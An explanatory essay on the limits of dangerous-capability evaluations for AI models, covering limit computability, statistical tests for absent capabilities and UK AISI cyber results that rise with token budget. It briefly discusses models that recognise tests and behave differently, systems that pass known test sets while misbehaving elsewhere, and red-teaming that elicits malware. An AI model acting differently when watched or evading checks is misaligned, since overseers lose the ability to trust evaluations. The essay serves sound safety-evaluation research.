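# Safety decisions based on estimates that never show they are complete

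## Why some safety estimates never show that they are finished

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, such as the ability to break into a computer network without human help. The result is usually a score, which can be too low because the model may be capable of more than testers have managed to get out of it. More effort moves the estimate closer to the true value, but testers can never tell whether it has got there. A quantity with this property is called a *limit-only quantity*. Examples include the most a model can do under the best possible testing and the number of holes left in a safeguard after a search for holes.

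Suppose a developer has to decide this week whether to release a model, and tests it on 100 hacking tasks. The developer's policy sets a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards, at solving more than 50% of the tasks. The testers control the *token budget*, the amount of text the model may read and write during one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model solves 10% of the tasks at 1 million tokens, 17% at 2 million, 24% at 4 million and 31% at 8 million. These numbers are invented, but scores in real cyber evaluations do rise with the budget. When the testers run out of time, the score is well under the threshold and still rising.

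They could have changed more than the budget. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, for example by telling it to write a plan before it types any commands or by training it further on solved hacking puzzles. Much of the work goes into the *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, such as a program that passes the model's commands to a real terminal and returns the output. If a better scaffold would have raised the score from 31% to 45%, the *elicitation gap* is 14 percentage points.

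The 31% is a *lower bound*, meaning the model's true ability is at least that high, because the model solved those tasks. A safety claim needs an *upper bound*, such as "at most 45%, whatever anyone tries", and a list of attempts can't supply one by itself. If doubling the budget again raised the score only to 32%, the score would have reached a *plateau*, where more effort brings almost no gain. That plateau may or may not be the true ceiling. A cautious developer also keeps a *safety margin* by acting as though the model had crossed the threshold once the measured score reaches 40%, which leaves ten points for whatever the test missed.

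Searches for flaws have the same structure. *Red-teaming* is a search for flaws or harmful abilities by people or programs acting as attackers. For example, a company might pay contractors to talk its model into writing malware. If the contractors find twelve ways to do it and the company blocks all twelve, the *residual risk* is the risk from any they missed. Test scores and red-team results go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For example, a company might argue that its model, when offered through a monitored website, gives an unskilled person no real help with a network attack.

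*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the difficulty as an asymmetry between mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, and safety research, which has to demonstrate what nobody can make it do. It recommends treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. This is sensible, but surviving the tests so far does not prove a claim, so someone still has to decide how much testing is enough.

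### Guesses that are eventually right

Logicians have had a theory of such estimates since 1965. An ordinary algorithm signals that its answer is ready by stopping. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, described algorithms that instead produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem in the limit if, after some finite point, all its guesses are correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, let a procedure "change its mind" any finite number of times and did not require that anyone be able to tell whether it has finished. Even at the correct answer, Putnam wrote, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". A function f is *computable in the limit* if there is an ordinary computable function g(x, t) whose values settle on f(x) as t grows.

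*Computing in the Limit* (van der Mude, 2013) lists examples, the best known of which is the shortest program that prints a given text. One can search for it by running all programs in rotation, a few steps each, and keeping the shortest one that has printed the text so far. This record can improve only finitely many times, so it is eventually right. But some shorter program may still be running, and there is no general method for determining whether it will ever print anything. A tester's best score so far is the same kind of record, except that it rises as it improves.

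A *modulus of convergence* would make a record like this usable. It specifies how much effort is enough to bring an estimate within a stated distance of its limit, so the developer can calculate an upper bound from a lower one. If the developer knew that 8 million tokens always bring the score within five points of its ceiling, then a measured score of 31% would mean a ceiling of at most 36%, and the model would be under the threshold.

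The best score so far never falls and cannot exceed 100%, so by the monotone convergence theorem it has a limit. But knowing that a limit exists doesn't always let us calculate when an estimate is close to it. Specker (1949) proved in *Nicht konstruktiv beweisbare Sätze der Analysis* that there is a computable sequence of fractions that never falls and is bounded, but has no computable modulus of convergence. This means no program can calculate, for every margin of error, a point after which the sequence stays within that margin of its limit.

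The construction can be described using a list of all computer programs, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At stage n, the procedure runs the first n programs for n steps each and adds up 1/2^k for every program k that has stopped by then. Each stage is a finite calculation, the sum never falls, and it never exceeds 1. Suppose someone had a computable modulus. To find out whether program 20 ever stops, they could compute a stage after which the sum can no longer rise by as much as 1/2^20, and run the procedure to that stage (or to stage 20, if that is later). If program 20 has not stopped by then, it never will, because stopping would add 1/2^20 to the sum. The same method would work for every program, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops. So there is no computable modulus. In a stronger version of the theorem, Specker showed that the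 limit need not be a computable number.

Only part of this carries over to the hacking test. A score on 100 tasks can rise at most 100 times, so after some number of tokens E it never rises again. The rule "use E tokens" is therefore a computable modulus, but nobody knows E. A Specker sequence is a worst case, and there is no particular reason to expect model scores to behave like one. It does show that knowing a sequence is rising and bounded is not enough to give a stopping rule, even for someone who can calculate every step.

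### Claims that one result can settle

The best score that testers have found with effort e is s(e), and the limit of s(e) as effort grows is S. If S is above 50%, some finite effort will produce a score above 50%, and that one run permanently proves that S is above 50%. No run can prove that S is at or below 50%, because any score in that range could also come from the early stages of testing a more dangerous model.

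Formal learning theory, the branch of philosophy and computer science that studies which questions inquiry can settle, calls a claim *verifiable* if evidence establishing it eventually turns up whenever it is true, and *refutable* if evidence against it eventually turns up whenever it is false. In the standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), "some raven is not black" is verifiable but not refutable, and "all ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable. Similarly, "S is above the threshold" is verifiable but not refutable, while the claim a developer wants to make, "S is at or below the threshold", is refutable but not verifiable.

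A best score can only improve, but some estimates move both up and down. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, distinguish settling a hypothesis with certainty from deciding it in the limit, where a method's verdict eventually stabilises to the truth, with no advance limit on how long this takes or how many times the verdict changes first. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black, and a sample of 100 white and 50 black swans fits both hypotheses. A rule that switches its conjecture whenever more than 70% of the observed swans have the other colour ends up right, possibly after many switches. A running average of how often a model refuses harmful requests similarly rises with one batch of requests and falls with the next.

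The best score so far can be too low but not too high. The verdict stays "below the threshold" until some run crosses it, so it changes at most once. Putnam thought it obviously better to have a fixed cap on the number of changes, and a cap of one is about as good as limit problems get. But while the verdict is still "below the threshold", evaluators can't tell from the cap whether it will change later.

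An old objection to this way of thinking is that convergence in the long run is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. Someone who declares a model safe for the first billion tests, and only then starts to look at the results, still converges. Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, traces the objection through the debate over the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who had justified a rule for estimating frequencies on the ground that it converges to the right answer if there is one. Schulte replies that a method should also reach the truth quickly and with as few retractions as possible. By those standards, the best rule for deciding whether some particle exists is to assume that it does not until an experiment detects it.

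Applied to AI testing, that rule becomes "assume the ability is absent until a test finds it", which would suit a developer in a hurry. But Schulte's standards are for judging conjectures, which a scientist can easily withdraw. Wrongly assuming that an ability is absent may put a dangerous model in the hands of the public, while wrongly assuming that it is present leads to some unnecessary safeguards. So the reply answers the objection as a matter of scientific method but doesn't settle whether to release a model.

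### Two futures for the same four scores

The scores from the hacking test fit at least two quite different continuations.

| Token budget | Score if it levels off | Score if it keeps climbing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 10% | 10% |
| 2 million | 17% | 17% |
| 4 million | 24% | 24% |
| 8 million | 31% | 31% |
| 16 million | 34% | 38% |
| 32 million | 35% | 45% |
| 64 million | 35% | 52% |

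The right-hand column adds seven points for every doubling and is above the threshold at 64 million tokens, while the middle column levels off at 35%. Both match the measured scores exactly, so no statistical test on those scores can distinguish between them. If anything, the steady gains of 7, 7 and 7 make the continued climb the more natural guess. A developer who expects levelling off should have a reason, such as evidence that the remaining tasks all need a skill not yet seen in the model.

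One more doubling, to 16 million tokens, would not reliably separate the two curves, because they differ there by only four tasks out of 100, and luck could easily produce that difference from one run to the next. A budget of 64 million tokens, eight times the largest tried so far, would separate them. It would not rule out a third curve that stays at 35% up to 64 million tokens and rises sharply at 500 million.

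A long flat stretch is weaker evidence that an estimate is complete than it looks. *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024) states a finite version of the theorem that bounded, rising sequences converge. For any tolerance and any length of stretch, the sequence must stay within that tolerance over a stretch of that length before some point that can be calculated in advance. In the hacking test, only 69 points are left to gain from 31%, so at most 13 doublings can add five points or more. At least one of any 14 further doublings must therefore add less than five, wherever the ceiling is. Gerhardy notes in *Functional interpretation and the finite convergence principle* that for Specker's sequences there may be no way to compute when the sequence has settled for good, although it is easy to compute a bound on when it will be temporarily calm. Because a plateau must eventually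 appear, whether at the ceiling or below it, it cannot show that the estimate is complete.

### The objection that a model is finite

A sceptic might argue that limits are irrelevant here because a trained model is a finite file of numbers, accepts inputs of finite length, and runs on a finite machine. On this view, testing every input would settle the question.

A search through every possible attack on a model could end in principle, but nobody will finish it in practice. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of just 1,000 tokens, compared with something like 10^44 possible positions in chess. An attacker can also build new scaffolds, retrain the model if its weights are public, or connect it to tools whose replies depend on the rest of the world.

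The figure for chess comes from *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), an ambitious recent attempt to prove that nobody can certify advanced AI as safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts the finite objection that exhaustive search can decide whether one specific, fixed, finite system is safe. The paper's impossibility results concern other questions. One rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, since such an algorithm could also decide which programs stop. Another rests on Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite machines.

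Gumbau Mezquita appeals to Trakhtenbrot in response to Melo, Máximo and colleagues' *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They accept that the alignment of an arbitrary model is undecidable, but point out that systems built from a finite set of proven operations can be proven aligned. They also want every AI system to be built so that it is guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this approach certifies one finite system at a time, and does not cover what a self-modifying system becomes next.

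A theorem also shows that testing a finite set of inputs can miss bad behavior indefinitely. For any tester that checks a finite set of inputs and passes every system that behaves well on them, it is possible to build a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. The tester will pass that system however long testing continues.

For real models it follows that there will be no universal checker that gives the right verdict on every system, and that a clean record on finitely many tests never logically entails good behaviour everywhere. The second point is the earlier one about refutable claims in heavier dress. It does not follow that any particular model is unsafe, or even that it is impossible to certify. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, and engineers regularly prove things about single programs. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about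 all finite machines, and a developer releases one model. The theorem on testing needs a system built around a test set known in advance, so a tester who draws inputs at random once the model is fixed has some protection, at least against failures that are not very rare. (A model that can recognise when it is under test comes uncomfortably close to the construction, though.)

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that even the fixed, finite case is intractable because it is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But PSPACE-hardness describes how the required time or memory grows across a family of problems, so it doesn't show that checking one model for one safety property is intractable. The claim that no procedure can solve the worst cases faster than exponential time is also too strong, because the assumption that P and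 PSPACE differ rules out only polynomial time. The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title, since it leaves whether a particular deployed system ever fails in this way to be settled by evidence about that system.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and presents a theorem that extends impossibility results for perfect safety, under general conditions, to safety with a small permitted error. Even if the theorem holds, the extended results still concern arbitrary systems. For a fixed model and a stated collection of prompts, random sampling puts an upper bound on the failure rate, and the tester can raise the confidence level by drawing more samples.

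### Deciding without the limit

The developer with the 31% score could limit the claim to a fixed amount of effort: "with this scaffold and at most 8 million tokens per attempt, the model solves 31% of these tasks". The developer can finish testing that claim, but it is reassuring only if attackers will not spend more or build something better. That reassurance goes out of date when tokens get cheaper or someone publishes a better scaffold.

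The developer could instead assume a rate of convergence. Suppose each doubling of the budget adds at most half as much as the one before. After a last gain of 7 points, all future gains together come to at most 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 7 points, so S is at most 38%. That bound would be low enough to settle the decision, but the measured gains were 7, 7 and 7, so the assumption has already failed twice. The developer would need other evidence for any assumed rate, such as results from similar models tested at far larger budgets. Using a safety margin also means assuming a limit on future gains. The ten-point margin from earlier would let this model through because 31% is below 40%, which would be a mistake on the climbing curve.

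The remaining option is to choose an action that does not depend on knowing the limit. The developer can treat the model as if it were over the threshold and add the stronger safeguards now, or first give access to a few vetted customers and keep the power to withdraw it. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer will have lost money, time and some goodwill. That is often reasonable when the losses are small or the release is reversible, but much less clearly so when the precaution means not releasing at all. The safeguards also need testing, and the twelve holes that the red team found are only a lower bound on the number that existed.

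## A statistical test for an absent capability

A developer can get an upper bound on how often a model succeeds by limiting the claim to one model, one scaffold and one token budget. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats "the model cannot do this" as the claim that its success rate p is below a stated threshold p0, such as 1%. This replaces "cannot" with "rarely does", which a finite number of trials can support. The test is one-sided and puts the burden of proof on the safety claim. The evaluator assumes that p is at least p0 and rejects that assumption only if the observed results would be very unlikely under it.

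### The zero-success rule

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 0.99 and n attempts in a row with probability 0.99^n. For 100 attempts that comes to 37%, so a model at the threshold would often produce 100 straight failures. The usual standard allows at most 5%:

(1 − p0)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p0). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p0, the denominator is about −p0, so the minimum n is about 3/p0. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The exact minimum is 299 clean trials for a threshold of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Conversely, n clean trials put p below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

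The 5% is an error rate of the procedure, meaning that a model with a success rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a model that passed has a 95% chance of having a success rate below 1%, because that probability also depends on how common capable models are among those tested.

The rule can fail a model that succeeds very rarely. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, the model has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts and therefore failing the test. An evaluator can allow one success by planning 473 trials, or two by planning 628.

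Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found several widely cited evaluations underpowered, meaning too small to support a negative finding at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives figures for eight named public test suites. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the result puts its harm rate below 0.57%. But a model that gives a harmful answer one time in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, and a 73% chance on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% threshold, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Two of the eight could not support a claim about harm rates at any size, because XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests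 and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

These figures assume independent trials, but test prompts often come in families of paraphrases. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the correction Kaur uses would reduce them to the equivalent of about 150 independent prompts and raise the bound to roughly 2%. Red-teaming by hand shrinks the count further, because an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last reply, has completed only one trial.

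The number of deployment attempts that a clean record covers also depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues split a task into four milestones and started two Gemini 1.0 models ten times from a prepared state at each one. Both models failed all forty attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many deployment attempts this record covers if the chance of completing the whole task must stay at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the model back to the start, the record covers 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, it covers 10. Both figures assume that the model does no better at any milestone in deployment than it did from the prepared states, which the forty failures cannot confirm.

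### Stopping when the result looks good

The zero-success rule fixes the number of trials in advance, but testers usually watch the results come in and are tempted to keep testing until the record looks good.

A model with a true success rate of exactly 1% should fail the test. The testers run 299 trials and declare the ability absent if they see no successes, which happens 5% of the time. Otherwise they continue to 473 trials, where the rule allows one success, and then to 628, where it allows two. Each check has a 5% error rate on its own, but a model that fails one check can still pass a later one, and testing stops at the first pass, so the overall error rate exceeds 5%.

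| Trials so far | Successes allowed | Chance of passing this check alone | Chance of having passed by now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |

After three checks the error rate has nearly doubled. It keeps rising with more checks because the observed rate fluctuates around 1% and eventually falls far enough below it to look significant. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who checks an ordinary test continuously is certain to get a "significant" result eventually, even when the assumption under test is true. Stopping early because the model succeeds does not raise this error rate, since it can only fail the model.

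### Tests that allow for repeated checking

The statistician Abraham Wald published a remedy in 1945, the *sequential probability ratio test*. Here it compares an unacceptable success rate of 1% with an acceptable rate of 0.1%. After every trial, the evaluator takes the probability of the results so far if the rate is 0.1% and divides it by their probability if the rate is 1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each failed attempt multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. Testing continues until the ratio either reaches 20, and the evaluator concludes that the rate is below 1%, or falls to 1/20, and the evaluator concludes that the ability is present.

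The threshold of 20 comes from an argument about gambling. If the true rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. A gambler who starts such a game with one unit and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units, so the 1 in 20 limit applies no matter when the tester chooses to stop.

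A record with no successes reaches 20 after 332 trials, and each success adds about 255 clean trials to that number. A model with a true rate of 0.1% passes about 98% of the time, after roughly 420 trials on average. A fixed test that passes this model about as often needs 628 trials, so the saving is about a third. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% over fixed tests with the same guarantees when the capability is absent. No test with a 5% error rate can reliably clear a model at the 1% threshold on fewer than 299 clean trials, so the zero-success rule is still the shortest for a model that never succeeds.

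A 95% *confidence sequence* gives a range for the true rate at every sample size, instead of a verdict, and there is a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance only at one sample size, chosen beforehand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple way to construct a confidence sequence, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible checks. The first check gets 3.04%, the second a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The tester can then check the range after every trial and stop for any reason.

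This freedom can require many more trials. The formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) needs about 32,000 trials without a failure to put the failure rate below 1%, because its margin of error is as wide for rare events as for common ones. Wald's ratio needs only 332 because it makes use of the rarity. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence sequence for a different quantity, the chance that the next session brings a kind of failure not seen before.

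### Testing for many capabilities

Developers usually test for several dangerous abilities. If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, each for a different ability, and every ability is present at the threshold rate, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 20 tests and a 1% threshold, this raises the number of trials each ability needs, all without a success, from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a correction based on Simes's test, which ranks the results by strength and applies the strictest cutoff only to the strongest result.

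A developer who publishes a list of abilities and calls each one absent needs to correct for multiple testing, but a developer who releases the model only if all 20 tests indicate absence does not. If any ability is present, a wrongful release requires the test for that ability to wrongly indicate absence, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

The Bonferroni correction can also work against safety. Studies of *uplift*, the extra help a model gives people who want to do harm, often start by assuming that the model makes no difference, and a strict correction then makes real harm harder to detect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends lenient corrections for these studies. It also recommends replacing the finding "no significant difference" with an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the effect lies within bounds set in advance, so a small sample can't pass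 by default. The same is true of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test.

### From thousands of trials to a billion uses

A record of 2,995 clean trials still allows a failure rate of just under 0.1%, or nearly a million failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion clean trials.

OpenAI can get further than an outside tester because it has real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take the openings of real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, though one forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. They expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, which is still 30,000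 cases in a billion. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes that the method loses resolution as events become rarer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses instead. They estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour, even if it has not done so yet. A query that has not produced the behaviour in a hundred tries may still produce it once in 10,000. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they need to predict how much the highest probability will rise as the number of queries grows.

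Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the best query in 100 works one time in a million, and the best in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives 2.67 for 10,000 queries, which means the best query would work about one time in 460. For 100,000 queries, the forecast is about one time in 60. Under this assumption, log(−log Q(n)) plotted against log n is a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test sample.

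One test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. Forecasts of the worst query among 90,000, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes this fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and the method produced them 34% of the time, a real improvement on the 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

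Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the worst query would work in more than half of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with less compute. The method steers the model towards such answers so that they turn up often enough to study.

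The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and attackers who adapt to the model's replies would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. They expect the line to continue, and it may, but nobody has checked it that far. The forecast therefore depends on an assumed rate of convergence, like the one the developer with the 31% score needed.

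### One way of asking

All these methods bound p for one fixed way of asking. Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure and the scoring rule, among other things, as well as the model. A partial remedy is to run the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. If the procedure usually detects the ability in that model, and rarely reports it in models that lack it, then a negative result on a new model is some evidence that it lacks the ability. Laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report how often the procedure succeeds on them. The check also overstates the procedure's reliability if the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

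Zhou and colleagues found the same limit in audits where the auditor chooses each case based on earlier results. They planted a chemistry weakness in a simulated system, and auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed the system. The auditors' statistics were correct, since the system had passed those particular audits.

Suppose the 100 tasks in the hacking test were a random sample from a large pool. A score of 31% would then put the model's success rate on the whole pool below 40%, with 95% confidence. The same score on 10,000 tasks would put it below 32%. But with the better scaffold, the model would still solve 45% of the tasks.

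## Scores that rise with the budget in UK cyber evaluations

In the invented hacking test, every doubling of the token budget added seven points. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar pattern in real tests and concluded that tests with the usual budgets miss part of what models can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes experiments that AISI and the company Irregular each ran on their own private hacking tasks. Evaluators usually limit the tokens, steps, time or money a model may use per attempt, to keep tests cheap and comparable. These limits used to make little difference, because many models lost track of long tasks and stopped making progress early. Since November 2025 the limits have made more difference, at least for hacking.

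AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used tools that condensed the earlier parts of an attempt so that the model could keep working once the full record was too long for it to read at once. Older and newer models both did better with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more at the top of the budget range. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not solve those tasks.

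Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, or 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the score would reach 100% after another 13 doublings, at about 400 billion tokens.

AISI's samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates. The experiments also couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

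### Attacks on a simulated network

Short hacking tasks test one skill at a time. To test a whole attack, AISI uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. Folkerts and colleagues described one of them, The Last Ones, in March 2026. It takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

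AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results from April 2026 for budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Models were still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. Three older models had 15 attempts each up to 10 million tokens but only five each up to 100 million, so their results at the higher budgets depend on few runs.

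A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from three to six could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second range that no model had solved before. A developer who keeps training a model after testing it therefore needs to test it again. AISI still caps tokens at 2.5 million for its time-horizon estimates, which track the length of tasks that models can complete. It accepts that the cap understates ability so that it can compare models over time.

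The ranges have since become harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, they succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but its failures don't show what it would do with a larger budget or a better scaffold.

### Seven benchmarks and their baselines

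In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect extends beyond hacking. In their main experiment, they ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), using the same scaffold. They added earlier AISI data on two cyber benchmarks. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, and five had attempted The Last Ones. In total, the data cover 12 models and seven benchmarks.

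The team ran each model five times on each task. In the main experiment, they ran it five more times under a second condition, to compare runs with and without feedback on whether the model's answers were correct. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and on most benchmarks a run succeeded if any answer was correct.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much scores on the five main benchmarks rose between the largest budget in common use and their own, much larger one. The last column below shows that gain divided by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

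| Benchmark | Baseline budget | Largest budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
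| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench scores rose nearly as much per doubling of the budget as FrontierMath scores. Their total rise was small, but the budget less than doubled, so there may be more to gain. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench scores rose little, both in total and per doubling. These figures are averages, and gains differed widely between models, especially on FrontierMath, where the subset had only 12 tasks.

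AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, gives a gain of about 25% for the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, which is much larger than the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points. The main reason is that the summary starts from 1 million tokens, so it includes the gains between 1 million and the largest budgets in common use. Its percentages are probably also relative increases. On FrontierMath, the extra 11.7 points brought the average to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%, which is close to the summary's figure of about 22% for maths and academic tasks.

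*AutoDataBench* (2026), an example from outside AISI, tests whether AI agents can write useful tasks for training other models. Scores were low when agents had 45 minutes. To find out whether the low scores were due to the agents or the time limit, *AutoDataBench* raised the limit to 180 minutes for the model kimi-k3 on the same 24 starting tasks. The model's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and on the part where it had done worst, from 0.06 to 0.44.

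### When a curve counts as flat

McFadyen and colleagues needed a rule for deciding whether a curve had levelled off by the end of the tested range. They took the gain over the last doubling of the budget and rescaled it to a tenfold increase. If y(B) is the score at the largest budget B, the measure is

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this multiplies the last gain by about 3.3. They called growth weak if g was below 1 point, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. The hacking test rose from 24% to 31% over its last doubling, so its g is 23. The curve that levels off at 35% would have a g of 3.3 at 32 million tokens and zero at 64 million.

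By this measure, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, and all six models' scores were still rising at 10 million on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models had levelled off but most of the newer ones were still improving, so a budget large enough for an older model may be too small for a newer one. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 had levelled off without feedback but was still improving when told whether its answers were correct. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

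A model needs only two late successes to count as still rising. Five runs at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks make 355 runs, so one extra success adds 0.28 points, for a g of 0.94. The label "still rising" therefore doesn't show how fast a model's score is growing, although AISI's finding of equal gains per doubling suggests that growth on these tasks was well above the minimum.

The same arithmetic makes the measure very strict on small benchmarks. On The Last Ones, one more step in one of five runs gives a g of about 2, so a model counts as flat only if none of its runs made any progress between 50 million and 100 million tokens. Two of the five models were flat, which qualifies AISI's report in April that models kept making progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score. A run that has completed all 32 steps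 can't raise the curve any further, so a flat end like Mythos Preview's can come partly from the test running out of steps.

### Flat ends that are not ceilings

In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, many runs ended long before they had used their budget. To save tokens, the software stopped a run if a second model judged that three or more answers in a row were equivalent. A stopped run adds nothing further to the curve, however large the budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, when models received feedback, they solved the task in 68.7% of runs, and the software stopped another 31.0% for repetition. Only 0.3% of runs used all 30 million tokens, so the flat end of that curve provides almost no evidence about what a model does with that many. The models may have been stuck, but the experiment didn't test whether a different prompt or a fresh start would have helped.

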